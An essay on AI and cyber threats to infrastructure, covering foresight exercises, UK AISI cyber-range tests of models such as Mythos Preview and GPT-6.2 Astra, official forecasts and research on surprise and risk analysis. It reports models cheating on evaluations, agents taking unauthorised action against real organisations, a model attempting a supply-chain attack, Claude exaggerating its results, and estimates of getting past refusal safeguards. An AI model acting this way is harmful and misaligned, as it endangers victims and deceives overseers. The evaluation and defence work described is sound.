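People who run foresight exercises reply that scoring the exercises misunderstands their purpose. In *Cyber Futures*, a paper on how the Canadian government uses foresight, Wilner (2020) argues that predicting the future is impossible and that the aim is to avoid being surprised by it. Wilner compares the future to a river delta with many branches. Planners who have thought about several branches should cope better with whichever one they reach, including those nobody thought likely.

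This is a good defence of the West Point stories, which Johnson never offered as forecasts. It works less well for ENISA's rankings, because the experts rated how likely the threats were, and it is fair to ask whether they were right.

If foresight exercises are meant to help people prepare, there should be evidence that somebody prepared differently because of them. There is plenty of evidence that governments hold such exercises and use the results in official documents. Wilner counts more than a dozen foresight units in the Canadian government, whose work goes into strategic plans, risk profiles and advice for new governments. Mattioli and Malatras write that ENISA's results allowed informed decisions about future research, but they do not name a decision there.

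The West Point workshop led the Army Cyber Institute and Arizona State University to plan two more a year for five years. Arizona State University (2019) lists 47 participants at the 2017 session, including people from the US Secret Service and several Army commands. The further workshops and the attendance show that the organisers and participants found the method worthwhile, but not that it changed how anyone protected critical infrastructure.

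One of the workshop's milestones was to extend cyber drills to the largest cities by 2024, and the institute ran drills with American cities in the following years. However, it held the first, in New York, in the same month as the workshop. The drills may have inspired the milestone, or the same people may have wanted both.

The best-documented changes came after real attacks. The Mirai attack helped bring about new laws on the security of connected devices. A California law in force since 2020 requires these devices to have unique passwords or make their owners set new ones, and the UK banned shared factory passwords in 2024. In the refrigerator story, the government makes no systemic changes to the security of household devices even after a dirty bomb attack, which is far more harmful than Mirai was.

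ENISA's influence on EU law is just as hard to establish. In September 2022, six months before ENISA published its full list, the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes manufacturers keep track of the software components in their products. The published list therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, but ENISA advises the Commission, so its experts could have influenced the proposal privately.

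Hauptman and Sharan (2013), in *Foresight of evolving security threats posed by emerging technologies*, are more optimistic. They describe an EU-funded project in which experts rated 33 technologies for how easily criminals and terrorists could abuse them, and they suggest that earlier studies of this kind might have reduced recent cybercrime. That claim can't be tested. Past infrastructure attacks give some reason to doubt it, because people were often warned and did not act, as with Mirai's factory passwords and the exposed controllers of July 2026.

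An organiser could cheaply test whether an exercise made a difference. Each participating utility would write down its planned spending and emergency procedures beforehand. A year later, the organiser would ask what had changed and why, and compare the answers with those of similar utilities that had applied but lost a draw for places.

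## Tests of AI models as attackers, and what has been seen in use

ENISA's panel ranked AI-enhanced attacks sixteenth among the threats of 2030 without testing an AI model. Evaluators can instead tell a model to break into a practice target, then record how far it gets. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, publishes many such tests. It studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years.

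### How evaluators test a model

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge. The model has to find and use a weakness in a small practice system to reach the flag, a hidden piece of text that proves it succeeded. AISI grades these challenges from beginner to expert level. No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

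AISI also estimates a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, at 80% reliability. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

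These challenges test one skill at a time, but an intruder at a power company has to gain a first foothold and then move through many computers to reach one that matters. Evaluators therefore build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack and defence. They can count the steps a model completes, so even a failed run is informative. The result depends on how much computing the evaluators allow. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Mythos Preview was still making progress near the cap, so its score may understate what it could do.

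Trials with human novices measure how much a model adds to what a person can do alone. In 2024 Meta published a trial in which 62 of its employees, about half of them security specialists, tried to break into practice systems with and without its Llama 3 model. The non-specialists got a little further with the model's help, but the difference could have been due to chance. That result is a poor guide to 2026, because models can now do much of the work themselves. Unlike tests of a model alone, such trials could still show whether an untrained person who had reached a pump's controls would know how to do harm with them.

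Evaluators also have to check how a model got its score. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds an answer left in the test environment gets credit for the challenge, but this doesn't show that it could break into anything else.

### The ranges of 2026

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees such skills as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision.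 If so, developers could make models better attackers without meaning to.

In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking OT, because it had got stuck in the range's office-computing sections. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in May a newer version became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three, but with so few attempts the improvement could easily be luck.

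AISI and the security firm SpecterOps then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a hardened company network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had built a weak path into its earlier ranges for models to find, but did not put one in Zero Energy. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run.

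| Range | What it simulates | First models to solve it | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in December | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 completed |

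*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the test range took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

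Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model has a high success rate, but only under the test conditions. If its true rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The count of successes can't show how much the error helped.

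### From a range to a utility

For a large utility, the most important difference between these tests and a real attack is probably the lack of defenders. In CISA's authorised test of a water utility, staff isolated the first computers within 20 minutes, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra typically had more than 15 hours undisturbed. The ranges used to test the model also had no penalty for setting off alarms. A town utility with two operators and nobody watching the network is closer to the test conditions, although it may have only a few computers to attack.

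Irregular, a company that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tasks on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of easy tasks, 15% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

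OpenAI defines a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. AISI judges that its results support a Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is stronger evidence that the models meet the second condition than Irregular's results are that they meet the first.

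Most of Zero Energy's lessons are about office computers. They are still worrying for a big utility, because the attackers in Ukraine in 2015 and at the large Polish heating plant worked through office networks. Cooling Tower is a more direct test, and its completion in May shows that these models can attack industrial equipment, at least in simulation. An attacker at a real plant would have to deal with old, undocumented equipment and operators who can switch to manual control.

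Anyone using the public version of a model is subject to its safeguards. OpenAI reports that, in tests of attempts to get round cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

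An attacker can avoid a company's monitoring by downloading a model and running it privately. AISI found that two such open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so with a gap of four to seven months, an equivalent open-weight model would appear between about March and June 2027. That is a rough estimate at best, because AISI cautions that its comparison can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in performance.

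### Models that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during simulated tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

During a routine AISI cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers it relies on.

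These incidents are useful evidence because the targets were live systems with their normal defences. They show that models can get into some live systems without a person planning the route. They are weak evidence about well-protected systems, because the methods were mostly simple. They also raise the possibility of an intrusion that nobody intended, which a threat model based on attackers' motives would miss. An evaluator's mistake is less likely to harm a town's pump than a hostile group is, but a controller that accepts commands from anyone would also accept them from a stray test.

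### How the official forecasts have done

The NCSC published its forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025, before any AI model had completed one of these test ranges. Each phrase it uses for likelihood stands for a fixed range of probabilities. "Almost certain" means 95% or more, "highly likely" 80–90%, "unlikely" 25–35%, and "remote chance" 5% or less. These definitions make the forecast easier to check than ENISA's ratings.

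| Forecast for the period to 2027 | Stated likelihood | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes intrusions more frequent and intense | Almost certain | The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| AI improves existing methods and does not create new routes | Highly likely | Right so far |
| More states, criminals and activists gain AI-enabled tools | Highly likely | Has happened |
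| The threat to weakly protected OT grows | Highly likely | Has happened, with a campaign against US controllers |
| Someone develops fully automated, advanced attacks | Unlikely | Early in simulation, unclear in real attacks |
| Every defender has access to AI for defence | Remote chance | Not yet |

The forecast about full automation has held up least well. The NCSC expected skilled people to remain involved throughout, but in an AISI test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network without any. One such result doesn't make the forecast wrong, since it gave full automation a 25–35% chance. The forecast was also about attackers, who may not yet have done this. The assessment also warned that AI was changing fast and that technical surprise was likely.

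The NCSC was right that AI would mostly help attackers do familiar things. On 24 November 2026 it said that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by AI agents. The attackers ran these agents with software that security testers had originally written for authorised work. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses were new and that good practice would have prevented nearly all of what the agency saw. The agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC expects this may change.

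Timing was harder to judge, even for the NCSC, which collects the reports. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November officials pointed to the surge in newly found flaws as evidence that this was under way, but that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Victims' reports may have taken weeks to arrive, or AI-assisted attacks may have partly replaced ordinary ones without raising the total much.

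An older forecast shows why such claims are difficult to check. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The number of incidents it classed as nationally significant then rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025. That fits the forecast, but the totals don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest, so the rise may have had nothing to do with AI.

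The NCSC's newer forecasts, in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and its annual report, extend to 2028 and are more specific about infrastructure. In June its chief executive, Richard Horne, told the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, that attackers would probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across essential services. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting UK infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May, and linked about 75% of them to states.

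In November the NCSC called it highly likely (an 80–90% chance) that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the NCSC thought China was probably the best equipped to conduct AI-powered attacks on infrastructure. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, sounds more certain than that estimate, with the UK "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

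Unlike most warnings, these forecasts include a country, a date and a probability. Checking them will still involve judgement, because "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that runs an AI model while it spreads, or malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. The second kind probably exists already, but investigators can rarely prove from a finished program who or what wrote it.

In September Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders could not yet let automated systems act freely on their own networks. In its November report, the agency argues that defenders have the lasting advantage because they own the network and can monitor and change it, provided that they invest. Small utilities own their networks but often lack the staff and money.

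### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) gives the clearest official evidence of AI use against industrial equipment. The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and EPA published it on 19 August 2026, three weeks after the attacks on water systems in Minnesota and elsewhere. It describes hackers preparing to attack PLCs made by the German company Siemens, using AI-generated scripts (short programs) that passed for ordinary monitoring software.

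The hackers looked for controllers that were poorly protected or ran outdated software, using the kind of internet scanning services that researchers use to count exposed devices. *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn* (Jones, 2026) lists energy, water, manufacturing and agriculture among the industries at risk.

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA judged that the hackers were mainly learning how particular installations worked and refining their tools, probably so that they could disrupt the equipment later. The advisory reports no stopped process or damaged machine, and it names no group or country. It is useful as a warning because owners could act before any harm occurred, but it is weaker as evidence of what AI-generated tools can do to a working plant.

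The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. Their opinion deserves weight because they have access to the scripts and to intelligence that outsiders lack. However, the advisory does not compare the AI-generated scripts with earlier ones or explain how the agencies know that AI wrote them. It also says the hackers relied on publicly available information, existing free software and known weaknesses. AI shortened the work of putting these together, but a competent programmer could have done it without AI.

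The agencies mainly advise owners to list their controllers, update them, take them off the internet, strengthen access controls and watch for unusual activity, none of which is specific to AI. They also repeat the earlier warning that contractors may leave a controller exposed without the owner's knowledge.

### What AI developers have caught

Companies that run AI models can see how customers use them, which gives them evidence that scans and incident reports don't contain. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the 2023 break-ins at Aliquippa and elsewhere. The group had asked ChatGPT about industrial controllers and their default passwords. OpenAI judged that the answers gave the group only limited help, which it could have got from public sources.

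Later cases were more serious. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese hacker who had used Claude for about nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and other infrastructure. In November 2025 it reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including chemical manufacturers, and had breached a few of them.

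Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work in the second campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points to make important decisions. This was close to the NCSC's forecast six months earlier that skilled hackers would automate parts of an attack while remaining in charge. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or invented passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its output.

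The AI's role grew from answering questions in OpenAI's 2024 report to doing most of the work in Anthropic's 2025 reports. Three reports are too few to show how common this is, and each covers only what one company noticed, as does Anthropic's larger study of banned accounts. Developers also have commercial reasons to present their models as powerful and their monitoring as effective, although reporting that criminals use their products may not be good for business.

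Developers' reports of misuse may also become less complete. The NCSC attributes the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. No company can monitor a model that a hacker has downloaded, and a reseller hides the real customer. If skilled attackers move to open models, developers could report less misuse even as total misuse grows.

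### Skill or exposure

The evidence supports two views of what puts infrastructure at risk. One is that AI lowers the skill needed to attack, so more people can do it, and each can do it more often. The other is that the risk comes mainly from utilities leaving poorly protected devices where anyone can reach them, and that AI makes little difference to that.

The 2023 attacks support the second view, because CyberAv3ngers broke into exposed controllers before AI could have done much of the work. The Siemens campaign also began with exposed devices. Without AI, such hackers would have needed more time or a better programmer, but their scripts would still have needed exposed controllers to connect to.

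The first view better explains who might attack and how often. Small towns have been partly protected because a week of a skilled person's work was worth more than an attacker could gain there. A run against a hardened network now costs $168, so cost is no longer much of a deterrent. Officials who think their town is too small to interest Iran may be right, but attackers with cheap automated tools can afford to target everyone.

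The two causes also interact. As an invented example, suppose a country has 3,000 exposed controllers, and AI raises the number of attempted attacks on them from 200 a year to 1,000, or about one for every three controllers. If owners take 2,700 of the controllers off the internet, attackers may concentrate on the remaining 300, which would then face more than three attempts each on average. Those 300 would be in more danger than before, though the disconnected ones would be much safer. The national count of exposed devices could therefore fall while the danger grows for the utilities least able to respond.

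Zero Energy weakens the second view for larger organisations. Its designers followed many recommended practices and still left routes that two models found. If attackers obtain that ability, closing the obvious openings will not be enough. An exhaustive search might have found the weakness in the private mobile network at the smaller Polish heating plant.

Defenders can run the same searches first. A British government project that used advanced AI to examine its own networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The NCSC now plans a £70 million centre to look for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the wider economy, though utilities would still have to fix the ones it found.

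The NCSC responded to Zero Energy the day AISI announced it, with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises its advice as reducing what is reachable from the internet and installing security updates within hours. An office can aim for both, but a water utility that has to plan an outage before updating a controller can't install updates within hours, so it has more reason to reduce what is reachable from the internet.

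## Research on forecasting and surprise

Tests of AI models measure what a new tool can do, but people still have to judge whether and when attackers will use it against a water supply or a power grid. Governments have often made such judgements badly. Historians, psychologists and statisticians have offered several explanations, mostly from studies of war and terrorism, which imply different remedies.

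### Signals and noise

In 1941 American intelligence could read Japan's top-secret codes and officials could predict most of Japan's diplomatic moves, but the attack on Pearl Harbor that December still surprised them. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) blamed noise, the mass of irrelevant information around the few signs that mattered. The true signals are easy to pick out after the event, but Wohlstetter wrote that beforehand a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

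Small utilities also have difficulty telling attacks from breakdowns. Officials in Braham, Minnesota, took the 2026 attack on their treatment plant for a breakdown until they heard from other towns. In an invented example, a pump stops without explanation in 90% of weeks when someone attacks the station and in 5% of ordinary weeks. If attackers strike in one week out of a thousand, staff will see about 50 harmless stoppages in that time and at most one caused by an attacker. An operator who assumed that every stoppage was harmless would be right about 98% of the time.

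In *Pearl Harbor Estimating*, an article for the CIA, Northridge instead thinks the Americans missed the attack largely because they held a faulty stereotype of the Japanese. Better filtering helps against noise, but analysts with a wrong idea of the enemy will explain away even a clear sign. The small towns that couldn't see why Iran would bother with them had this second problem, because federal agencies had already warned them.

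Noise also matters less when a false alarm does little harm. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who must decide, under uncertainty, whether to alert a decision maker now or wait to learn more. The right moment to warn depends on the evidence, how fast the crisis is moving and what the decision maker cares about. In the pump example, a utility that checked every unexplained stoppage for an intruder would make two or three checks a year, which is manageable even though almost all of them would find nothing.

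### Failure of imagination

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, lists failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Despite the "failure of imagination", the commission found that several people had thought of flying planes into buildings before the attacks. In 1995 a captured bomb plotter told Philippine police about a plan to fly a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1999 analysts at the US aviation regulator described a "suicide hijacking operation" and judged it unlikely, because hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as too unrealistic.

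These officials judged the unfamiliar attack by the goals of earlier hijackers. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that one more warning would have been hard to notice among tens of thousands. Hindsight also makes some warnings look more useful than they were. A national intelligence estimate from 1995 named civil aviation as a likely target, along with the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids and sports arenas. A list that broad was almost bound to include the eventual target, but it gave officials no reason to act on civil aviation first.

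The commission wanted agencies to make imagination routine. It described four steps that analysts had developed after Pearl Harbor: think of ways to launch a surprise attack, identify signs that someone is preparing the most dangerous ones, collect intelligence on those signs, and adopt defences. The commission believed that if analysts had worked through the hijacking from the terrorists' side, they would soon have seen that the plotters needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die, which was a sign somebody could have looked for.

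Schneier (2009), in *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security*, rejects the 9/11 Commission's diagnosis of a failure of imagination. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had hired science fiction writers for a day to invent terrorist plots, an exercise Schneier called "embarrassing". Schneier attributes the attacks' success to poor central coordination and poor local control at the FBI, and some luck. The commission's evidence partly supports this view, since officials had imagined the attack but done little about it.

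Both explanations fit some attacks on infrastructure. A lack of imagination does not explain the attack on American water controllers, because agencies had described it months before July 2026. The attackers' route at the smaller Polish heating plant had no known precedent, so an engineer could have helped there by asking how someone might misuse the private mobile network.

### Why detailed scenarios seem likely

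A more detailed version of an event cannot be more likely than the event itself. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge the more detailed version to be more likely, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy.

Some of their evidence came from 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion with a suspension. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion was only one of the ways in which a suspension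 might come about.

In one study, 245 Canadian students judged a specific disaster more likely than a broader category that included it. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people, and a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake that caused such a flood. The earthquake gives the flood a cause, which makes the scenario more convincing.

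The conjunction fallacy can mislead anyone who ranks threats by discussing scenarios, such as the refrigerator botnet from the 2016 threatcasting workshop. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about a 33% chance of happening. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios also distract people from outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. If a pump can fail in 50 independent ways, each with a 1% chance in a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%, yet few people would write a scenario about any of them.

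Rewording a question can remove much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% wrongly gave a higher figure for the second question. The share fell to 25% when students were asked how many out of 100 men, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy with this approach but does not share Gigerenzer's wish to discard the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the results do not show how often experts make the mistake at work. Still, a town council could ask its engineer, "Out of 100 towns like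 ours, how many will lose water next year for any reason, and how many because of an attack?"

Vivid scenarios can also misdirect money. Schneier (2005), in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, points out that defending against a specific plot works only if the defender guesses right. A government that spends billions protecting subways has wasted the money if terrorists bomb a bus. Officials still have a reason to defend specific targets, because after an attack the public will ask why the target was unprotected and will not accept that nobody knew it was at risk. Schneier would spend more on investigation, which can stop attackers whatever their plans, and on emergency response, which limits the harm from any attack.

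Some unfamiliar threats still need specific defences. A paper by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, which Schneier (2009) shared in *Research on Movie-Plot Threats*, offers a way to sort them. Planners first set aside new threats that existing security already covers, then rank the rest by how easily attackers could carry them out. They would set aside an AI-written script that needs an exposed controller, because taking the controller off the internet defeats it, but they would have to rank an attack through a private mobile network.

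### The risk formula and attackers who adapt

Many agencies rank targets with a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss, a measure engineers have long used for earthquakes and equipment failures.

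Suppose a region has a northern and a southern water plant, and an attack on either would cause a loss of 10 if the plant is unprotected. Experts expect one attack, with an 80% chance of hitting the northern plant and a 20% chance of hitting the southern one. Fully protecting the northern plant should therefore cut the expected loss from 10 to 0.2 × 10 = 2. But if the attacker notices and attacks the southern plant, the loss is still 10. Suppose the same money could instead halve the loss from an attack on either plant, to 5.

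| Defence | Expected loss if the experts' odds hold | Loss if the attacker picks the weaker plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Northern plant only | 2 | 10 |
| Half-protection at both | 5 | 5 |

Protecting the northern plant looks best on the experts' odds, and half-protection is best if the attacker can switch.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the formula fails in general against attackers who can learn. In one of their examples, attackers who know the defender's ranking of five possible attacks avoid the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too hard. They carry out the third, which makes the ranking wrong because the top two attacks now have no chance of happening.

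Secrecy does not solve the problem. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each attack to 200,000. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and tries A if it won't. Defending only against B, the attack more likely to succeed, then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

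Records of past attacks can mislead as well. Brown and Cox invent a history in which some attackers are elite and the rest ordinary.

| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen defences against A, which seems four times as likely to succeed. But B works about twice as often for both kinds of attacker. A has the better overall record only because elite attackers usually chose it. If the new defences pushed everyone towards B, each group would succeed about twice as often as before. Analysts of infrastructure attacks could make the same mistake, because incident records rarely show how skilled the attackers were.

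Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula as a useful first indicator of risk, replied that intelligence analysts do take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of things they do not know, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but their examples do not show how often the formula gives bad advice in practice, and switching targets takes time and skill that attackers may lack. Criminals who scan the internet for any device with a factory password are less likely to adapt to one utility's defenses. A utility that changes its password will probably escape most of them, even if they move on to someone else.

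Brown and Cox would consider every set of odds consistent with what the defender knows, rather than a single set, and choose the defence whose worst result is least bad. In the example of the two plants, that means giving both half-protection.

### Ten years without an attack

No recorded cyberattack has caused a blackout through hijacked appliances. Researchers disagree about how much harm such an attack could do to a grid, and the lack of recorded cases is surprisingly weak evidence of how often to expect one.

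Suppose nobody has recorded a case in ten years, and that such attacks occur at random at a steady rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in ten years is e^(−10r). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which ten quiet years would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−10r) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ 10 ≈ 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 a year

According to the statistical rule of three, if no attack occurs in n years, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the annual rate is about 3/n. Ten years without an attack are therefore compatible with a true rate of one every three or four years. Lowering the bound to one attack in a hundred years would take 300 years without an attack.

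A best guess would be lower than the upper bound. For ten years with no events, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from few observations, gives (0 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 8% a year. That figure depends heavily on the rule's starting assumption that every chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the ten years began. An analyst who started out more sceptical would get a much lower number from the same record.

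Pooling countries gives more data, but the resulting estimate is reliable only if their risks are similar. Ten years without an attack in any of 30 countries would cut the bound to about 0.01 per country per year, but most of those countries may have had few internet-connected appliances and no determined enemy. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, since ten years ago there were fewer such devices and no AI model could run an attack.

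Because nuclear accidents are rare, engineers assess a plant's risk by splitting an accident into steps, such as a pump failing and its backup failing too, and estimating the probability of each step from its own records. An analyst could do some of this for the appliance attack, because the sizes of some botnets are known and researchers have used simulations to estimate how many devices the attack would need. But there are no records for estimating how likely someone is to decide to attack.

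### How good forecasters are

Brown and Cox supported their case with research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found in 2005 that the probabilities experts gave for political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Later work, much of it by Tetlock, suggests that finding was too pessimistic. Between 2011 and 2015, the research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which teams competed to forecast world events. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), the project Tetlock helped to lead had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that scoring the forecasts made it possible to identify people and methods that did substantially better than the baselines. The best participants became known as superforecasters.

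Superforecasters have done worse at predicting AI progress. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how well AI models would score on standard tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated it.

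The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison in 2022 with 169 people. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results AI models achieved on three tests, while the superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Forecasters may have underestimated AI progress because they habitually expect slow change, which serves them well on most subjects.

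The tournament closest to this subject ran from early 2022 until June 2023. Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023), in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament*, put 43 questions about cybersecurity to users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Six could not be settled, some because a company had stopped publishing the relevant statistic. Of the 31 yes-or-no questions that were settled, 30 had the answer "no". Forecasters gave the correct answer a probability above 50% on 28 of the 31.

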